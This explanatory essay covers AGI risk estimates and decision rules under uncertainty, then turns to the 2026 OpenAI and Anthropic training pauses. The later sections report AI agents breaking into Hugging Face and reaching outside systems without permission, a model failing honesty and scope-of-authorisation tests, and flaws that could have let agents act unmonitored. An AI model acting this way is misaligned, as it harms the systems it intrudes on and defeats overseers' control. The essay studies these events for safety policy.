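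A shared definition would remove only some of the spread in forecasts. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better than humans. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. This 13-year shift makes the forecast a poor basis for a fixed timetable, but it is good evidence that the researchers had been surprised.

### What experts say about the chance of catastrophe

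The most thorough attempt to estimate the probability of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The institute later brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to find out why they disagreed.

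| Who answered | Event | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | About 0% to 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI ever causes extinction or a similarly permanent, severe loss of human power | 5% | – |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | – |
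| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.1% | – |

Only rows about the same event are strictly comparable. Wording also affects the estimates. Researchers in the 2023 survey who were asked only about catastrophes caused by a loss of control gave a median of 10%, twice the median among those asked about AI catastrophes of every kind. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

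Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. According to the tournament's report, few participants changed their minds, even though the tournament paid them for persuading others. The two groups in the later study differed mainly in general outlook. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics distrusted these and expected large changes to come slowly. Much of their dispute is about timing, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with a median probability of some severe harm to humanity from AI of 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

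Averaging forecasters' answers hides their disagreement. If one forecaster says 20% and nine say 1 in 10,000, the mean is 2%, which none of them believes. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AGI and warns that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. The mean is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths, but a government should know when, as in the example above, almost all of it comes from one person's estimate.

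Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement comes from expressing two kinds of doubt as one number. He would ask each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against, and how much is unknown. The probability of a catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 both give a probability of 25%, though the second claims to know almost nothing.

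The extra questions are worth asking, but the answers are difficult to combine. Suppose two independent experts find the evidence for catastrophe 15% and 20% convincing. Their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn admits that the method can give strange results and that it is also an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

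### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a developer presents an argument that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that this is only the chance if the argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

If the argument has 1 chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, this gives

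(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

"Probing the Improbable" discusses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. The paper argues that a tiny calculated risk offers little reassurance unless the chance that the argument behind it is wrong is at least as small. It does not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Its examples of mistakes include the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react, but it did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

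A second, equally reliable argument would cut the risk to about 1 in 90 million if it were independent of the first. As with layers of safeguards, it would help much less if both arguments relied on the same tests.

The weak point of the formula is the 1%, because nobody can calculate how dangerous a system is if the reasons for thinking it safe are mistaken. Replacing the 1% with one in a million reduces the answer by a factor of 5,000, to 2 in a billion. The formula therefore can't give a reliable estimate of the risk, but it does show when someone else's estimate is too low to be credible.

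Large estimates are affected much less. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed, the combined estimate is about 45%, half the original. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, so any allowance for error must be a guess. That is true, but leaving out the allowance amounts to guessing that the chance of error is zero.

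### Fat tails

Expected harm can come mostly from events too rare for anyone to have observed. Suppose an accident that kills 100 people happens once in 100 years, which is one expected death a year. The table shows how many expected deaths a year larger accidents add if an accident that kills ten times as many people is 100, 10 or 5 times less likely.

| Deaths in the accident | 100 times less likely | 10 times less likely | 5 times less likely |
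|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001 | 1 | 128 |
| Total, including the sizes between | 1.1 | 8 | 255 |

In the first column, the tail of the distribution is thin, so an analyst can ignore the largest accidents. In the last column, the tail is fat, and half of the expected deaths come from an accident that happens about once in 8 million years. No analyst could use accident records to distinguish that rate from one a hundred times lower.

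In a 2009 analysis of climate change, Weitzman, the economist who argued for discounting the far future at the lowest possible rate, derived what he called the "dismal theorem". When scientists have few observations, they are unsure how widely outcomes vary as well as where the average lies. Accounting for both uncertainties fattens the tail of the estimated distribution, even if the true distribution has a thin tail. Weitzman then added a common economic assumption, that the harm from a loss grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and under a cost-benefit analysis society should give up almost everything to avoid the danger.

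William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinity requires both a sufficiently fat tail and the assumption of unlimited loss. People accept small risks of death in return for money, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. The argument he was answering would also require unlimited spending on preventing asteroid impacts. Robert Pindyck added that if losses are capped, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one, and that several catastrophes compete for the same budget.

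Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He accepted that a real analysis needs a limit, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. For AGI, counting only people now alive removes the infinity by limiting the loss to about 8 billion deaths. The problem in the table's last column remains, because the rows that matter most are the ones without data. The theorem also doesn't automatically favour stopping, since caution can have a fat tail too if a pause could let a dictatorship build AGI first.

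### Should governments ignore estimates of extinction risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their argument has five premises:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability can provide one only if it comes from past cases, from a reliable theory or from a forecaster with a proven record.
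3. There are no past cases similar enough.
4. There is no reliable theory.
5. Nobody can establish a forecaster's skill at predicting events like this one.

The first premise is less one-sided than it looks, because while restricting AI limits companies' freedom, allowing it exposes everyone else to a danger that they too could reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas drug laws put it on whoever creates the risk.

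The third and fourth premises are hard to deny. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk reliably because they have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and because nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests. No similar evidence exists for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that the estimates for AI rest on so little evidence.

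They support the fifth premise with a thought experiment. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never reports less than 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, so exaggerating rare dangers would be practically undetectable.

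The number is so large mainly because the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, the differences between the questions would cancel out, and about 100,000 would be enough under the same scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough, which is still a lot but manageable for testers. It is harder to determine whether someone who is good at predicting rare floods and coups is also good at predicting the effects of AGI.

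Supporters of forecasting reply that forecasters' records on AI can be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-term predictions with events. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that anyone who trusted any of the figures should prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk because of their reputation, and these results weaken the case for doing so. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so the record doesn't show whose estimate is right.

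Another reply is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still rely on one implicitly. Suppose a delay would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government values at $100 trillion. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the delay is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the delay as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about probability when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment at AI Snake Oil, arguing that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

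Governments can also use a range instead of a single figure. The medians in the table of forecasts run from 0.1% to 25%, with the 0.2% threshold in between, so they can't settle whether to accept the $100 billion delay. But a measure that had the same effect for $1 billion would be worthwhile above 0.002%, and every median is higher than that. The estimates are therefore good enough to justify cheap precautions but too unreliable to decide, by themselves, about expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that they are "too unreliable to inform policy" is right about expensive precautions but wrong about cheap ones.

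Even a reliable probability of extinction would not show a government how much its policies could change the risk. A comment under the essay notes that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids without considering what people do about it, whereas AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster who says 1% may be assuming that governments will regulate AI strictly. If a government then cites the 1% as a reason not to regulate, it removes the condition that made the estimate low. Experts should therefore estimate the probability both with and without each proposed measure.

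## Deciding when probabilities cannot be trusted

Estimates of AGI risk are good enough to justify cheap precautions, but a government considering an expensive one, such as a halt, needs a decision rule that works without agreed probabilities. The best known of several such rules is the precautionary principle, which has a weak version that few people reject and a strong version that may be impossible to follow.

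### The precautionary principle

Governments endorsed the weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is an argument against waiting for proof, but it doesn't help governments choose a measure, because they could cite it to justify either inspecting AI developers or banning them.

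The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" where nobody fully understands their potential harm to nature. A similar rule for AGI would forbid developing it, because nobody fully understands its potential harm either.

The law professor Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Halting AGI development may leave diseases uncured or let a dictatorship build AGI first. A rule that forbids building AGI because a catastrophe is possible would therefore forbid the halt too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the unfamiliar ones.

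The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the objection defeats only versions of the principle that don't specify how bad the harm and how strong the evidence must be. A usable version specifies both, for example by requiring precautions wherever there is a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Steel adds a consistency test, which applies the same condition to each precaution and rules out any that meet it. A carbon tax passes because, although it might slow economic growth, there is no plausible route from it to catastrophe. Among the precautions that pass, governments should choose the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

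Steel's reply shows that the principle need not be paralysing, but it settles little about AGI. If a permanent dictatorship built on AGI is as plausible as AGI escaping control, a halt by one country fails the consistency test. A halt that every country observed might pass, and so might safeguards that slow development only slightly. The principle therefore favours precautions that don't let a less careful developer take the lead.

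### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future.

Suppose a government can let developers proceed, halt them, or allow gated development, in which a developer must pass a safety review before each step to a more capable model. The scores are invented.

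| Policy | AGI is benign | Danger gives warning | Danger gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Gated development | 80 | 60 | −600 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If AGI is benign, the best score is 100, so a halt has a regret of 90. The next table shows each policy's worst score and largest regret, with and without the future in which danger comes without warning.

| Policy | Worst score, three futures | Worst score, two futures | Largest regret, three futures | Largest regret, two futures |
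|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | −50 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Gated development | −600 | **60** | 600 | **20** |
| Halt | **0** | 10 | **90** | 90 |

Both rules choose the halt when all three futures are included, and gated development when the no-warning future is left out. Neither rule uses a probability, but the choice still depends on whether the government takes the no-warning future seriously enough to include it.

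Once that future is in the table, maximin leads to the same choice whether that future's probability is one in two or one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that people who lived by maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends the rule only under four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls. There must be no reliable probabilities, the other options must have unacceptable outcomes, the chooser must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and every future considered must be realistic. AGI plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to argue for, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the difference between 10 and 80.

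Minimax regret has its own fault, because adding a policy that nobody should take can change which of the others it chooses. For example, a reckless policy might score 800 if AGI is benign, −50 if danger gives warning and −5,000 if it gives none. The rule would never choose this policy, but including it raises the best benign score to 800. The largest regret is then 790 for a halt and 720 for gated development, so the rule switches to gated development.

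With these scores, gated development has a higher expected value than a halt if the chance of danger without warning is below about 8% to 10%, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. The government therefore needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below roughly 10%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Even that may be too hard for AGI, since expert estimates of catastrophe fall on both sides of 10%.

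### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) searches for such break-even points across thousands of possible futures. Its users look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, instead of the best policy for one forecast. The method, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, has five steps:

1. The parties list their aims, the available policies, the uncertainties and the models that link them.
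2. Analysts run each policy through many combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely any combination is.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again.
5. The parties compare the surviving policies and judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to matter.

RAND used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles in the 2000s. The agency's existing plan became too expensive in roughly a quarter of several hundred simulated futures, mostly those in which the climate became drier, less rain soaked into the ground and imported supplies shrank. The agency could then consider how to handle that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

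In the third step of the AGI example, gated development does worse than a halt once the chance of danger without warning exceeds about 8% to 10%. The fourth step is to look for a way to raise that limit. If better containment cut the loss from 600 to 300, gated development would do better than a halt until the chance reached about 14% to 19%. An official who puts the chance at 12% would have preferred a halt to the original plan but could accept the revised one, as could a colleague who puts it at 1%.

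The main difficulty is the first step. The water agency had models of rivers and rainfall, but nobody has a trusted model of how AGI policy affects the chance of catastrophe. Lempert recommends using several rival models and letting the people affected take part in the analysis. This helps when experts disagree about known possibilities, but running the models more times won't reveal a route to catastrophe that all of them omit.

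### Plans with signposts

Planners who can't predict the future can write an adaptive plan, which sets out what to do now, which signs to monitor (its signposts) and what to do if they appear. London's plan for tidal floods, Thames Estuary 2100, is one example. The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and adjusts the timing of later works. In 2023 it moved the date for raising some upriver defences from 2065 to 2050.

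The equivalent for AI developers is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help or else delay the model. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that point can still agree on what to do if it does.

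Such a commitment works only if the signpost comes early enough, someone can measure it, and the developer can't ignore it. If a dangerous skill doubles every four months and the safeguard takes eight months to build, the signpost has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, it has to be set at a sixteenth. A signpost that was early enough last year may be too late now. London's planners have decades to act, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of regaining internet access.

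### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In 2026 both companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons. The last column is based on what they had published beforehand.

| Company and date | Trigger | What it stopped | For how long | Was there a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work had new controls | None published |
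| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the models; until 28 August for the largest run | Partly |
| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | None published |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Only for the affected run |
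| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety and alignment tests | The model's October release | Permanently; a successor came out on 17 November | Internal standards |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No |

The August pause came closest to following a written rule. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra work continued where it met new security requirements, while a "significant number" of other tasks stayed on hold. That arguably satisfied the rule, since OpenAI had by then specified the requirements. But the framework did not prescribe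 the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of concerns about cyberattacks.

Anthropic's pause was more surprising. In mid-August the company was saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the incidents behind it happened during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation after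 encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a warning that came before any harm to customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that honesty was among the areas where the model failed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done. OpenAI's decision was sensible, but outsiders had no published pass mark to judge it by, because none of the three risk categories in OpenAI's framework measures honesty. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

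### How the September pause ended

OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Waiting is valuable when it produces information, as this pause did.

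The restart shows how little outsiders could check. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

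Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The record supports him, since most of the pauses began after an agent had already got out, and in every case the company itself decided how much to stop and when to restart. Still, an ad hoc pause is much better than none, and both companies did stop valuable work while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

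### Would a written rule have worked better?

One simple rule relies on a warning sign that is easy to define. If an agent in training or testing reaches the internet without permission, all runs with equally capable models stop until someone outside the research team has confirmed the repair. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, so this rule would have stopped the tests about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have applied again on 20 September.

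The drawback is that the rule might apply constantly. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of those cases may share a cause, but a rule that halted all training for each of them would soon have little support inside the company. A graduated rule would probably last longer, and could stop only the affected run the first time, then all similar runs if the same thing happened again within a month.

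In August, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute limit on resolving top-level alerts. This is an if-then commitment with a clear trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping. The company was still working on a framework for its wider practices in late September, when it published its guidelines on safety cases for training. It has since introduced safety reviews that make its policy a form of gated development, though OpenAI controls the reviews itself.

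### Calls to pace the frontier

During the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping development.

Amodei argued in a September essay that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, but that progress would "still seem fast". In November he proposed a law that would block training or deployment when a model reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is an if-then commitment that a government would enforce. He also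 proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait doesn't depend on anyone noticing danger, so it offers some protection even without warning, but someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to require it.

Anthropic itself has delayed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Amodei says the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, or how reliably the model acts as humans intend. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to this kind of work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. The delay improves on the earlier pauses because it began before anything went wrong. However, Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't "satisfied" by January,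 which is not a measurable sign.

OpenAI's capability thresholds, proposed on the same day, would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is appealing because it is closely related to the error that developers track in training, which falls fairly predictably as they add data and computing power.

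However, a model's particular abilities do not follow as predictably, as Kolt and colleagues point out. A regulator could therefore learn from a perplexity threshold that a model was more capable in general, but not whether it had learned to hide its actions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. It wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which seems essential, but did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

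### Attempts to apply these methods to AI policy

Researchers have recommended the methods for AI more often than they have tested them. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) proposes trying out regulations in simulations and treating each policy as a hypothesis to revise. Paz reasons that companies adapt to rules, so a rule may move harm somewhere less visible instead of preventing it.

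Two RAND papers apply the thinking behind RDM without its large-scale computation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) compares four hypothetical futures in which advanced AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse do different amounts of damage. He argues that a country good at limiting and recovering from such damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, and that this ability matters more in the worse futures. That makes resilience a good hedge. But the comparison covers only four futures, and none includes human extinction, the extreme case that dominates the maximin example.

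*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep its long-term options open. The strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of development. Resilience would help under many assumptions, but much less if the danger came from a system that America had built too quickly.

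Existing rules are loosely adaptive. Kolt and colleagues found that four prominent American, European and Chinese frameworks could all change, but that none specified what information should lead to a change. For example, the EU can revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act doesn't make clear what the EU would have to learn first. They think this lack of detail may be an advantage, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But without signposts, an official who wants to put off a change can always ask for more evidence.

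No developer or regulator appears to have published a full RDM study of a real decision about frontier AI. The length of the proposed waiting period would be a good candidate. Analysts could vary their assumptions about the speed of progress, how long tests take and how rivals behave, and look for the conditions under which 14, 60 or 90 days is too short.

### Choosing futures is partly a judgement about probability

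Critics say, correctly, that these rules only hide the probabilities. Leaving the no-warning future out of the table amounts to treating its chance as negligible, and including it under maximin gives it decisive weight. Someone who wanted a particular answer could also invent a future to produce it, such as one in which only AGI can save humanity from a plague.

Steel's consistency requirement limits this kind of abuse because every future has to meet the same standard of evidence. RDM goes further by showing how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. The parties still have to judge probability, but they know which judgement the decision depends on.

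The events of 2026 are evidence for both kinds of dangerous future. OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that danger often gives notice. But METR and Redwood's discovery that agents could have kept their actions from being monitored makes danger without warning look realistic too. The 60 points for gated development also depend on someone acting on the warning, and OpenAI carried on testing in the weeks before the break-in.

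### Learning may come too late

An adaptive plan works only if there is time to adapt, and Kolt and colleagues warn that there may not be. They compare the problem to a pandemic, where closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and does little once it has spread. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

This is a good reason to set signposts early and to prefer signs that appear before release. It doesn't show that governments should always act at once, because a mistaken early measure can also be hard to reverse. A sensible compromise is to build the ability to act before deciding whether to use it. For example, governments could give a regulator the legal power to stop a training run and have developers practise shutting one down. These preparations cost little compared with a halt, and without them governments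 couldn't act when a signpost is reached.

### Rivals may not wait

If a country or company halts alone, someone else may build AGI instead. In a fourth future, where a careless rival goes ahead regardless, the invented scores might be −800 for proceeding, −700 for gated development, because a careful developer keeps some influence, and −1,000 for a halt. The worst score is then −1,000 for both proceeding and halting, and −700 for gated development, so maximin now favours gated development. The largest regrets are 1,000 for proceeding, 600 for gated development and 300 for a halt, so minimax regret still favours the halt. The two rules now disagree, and the government needs some other basis for choosing between them.

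The objection is weaker for short pauses. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, an 11-day pause would lose a little ground and a six-week pause a noticeable amount, but a year-long pause could lose the whole lead. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

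Companies could also make their promises conditional, for example by agreeing to stop for a month if the others do. Each would need proof that the others had stopped, which self-reported perplexity figures can't provide. Anthropic hopes to make its rivals safer by competing with them, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. A company that cites its rivals as a reason not to stop should therefore consider how far it is causing them to race.

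### Caution has costs

Safeguards postpone whatever good AGI might do, and they also take money and computing power. OpenAI says securing its research systems came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. It estimates that its new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

These losses vary enormously between measures. In the invented table, gated development gives up 20 points if AGI turns out to be benign, and a halt gives up 90. The pauses of 2026 gave up relatively little. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though a single day's trading is weak evidence of the cause or the long-term effect. A permanent halt would give up far more than any of these pauses, so the survival of both companies is not evidence that the world could easily bear one.
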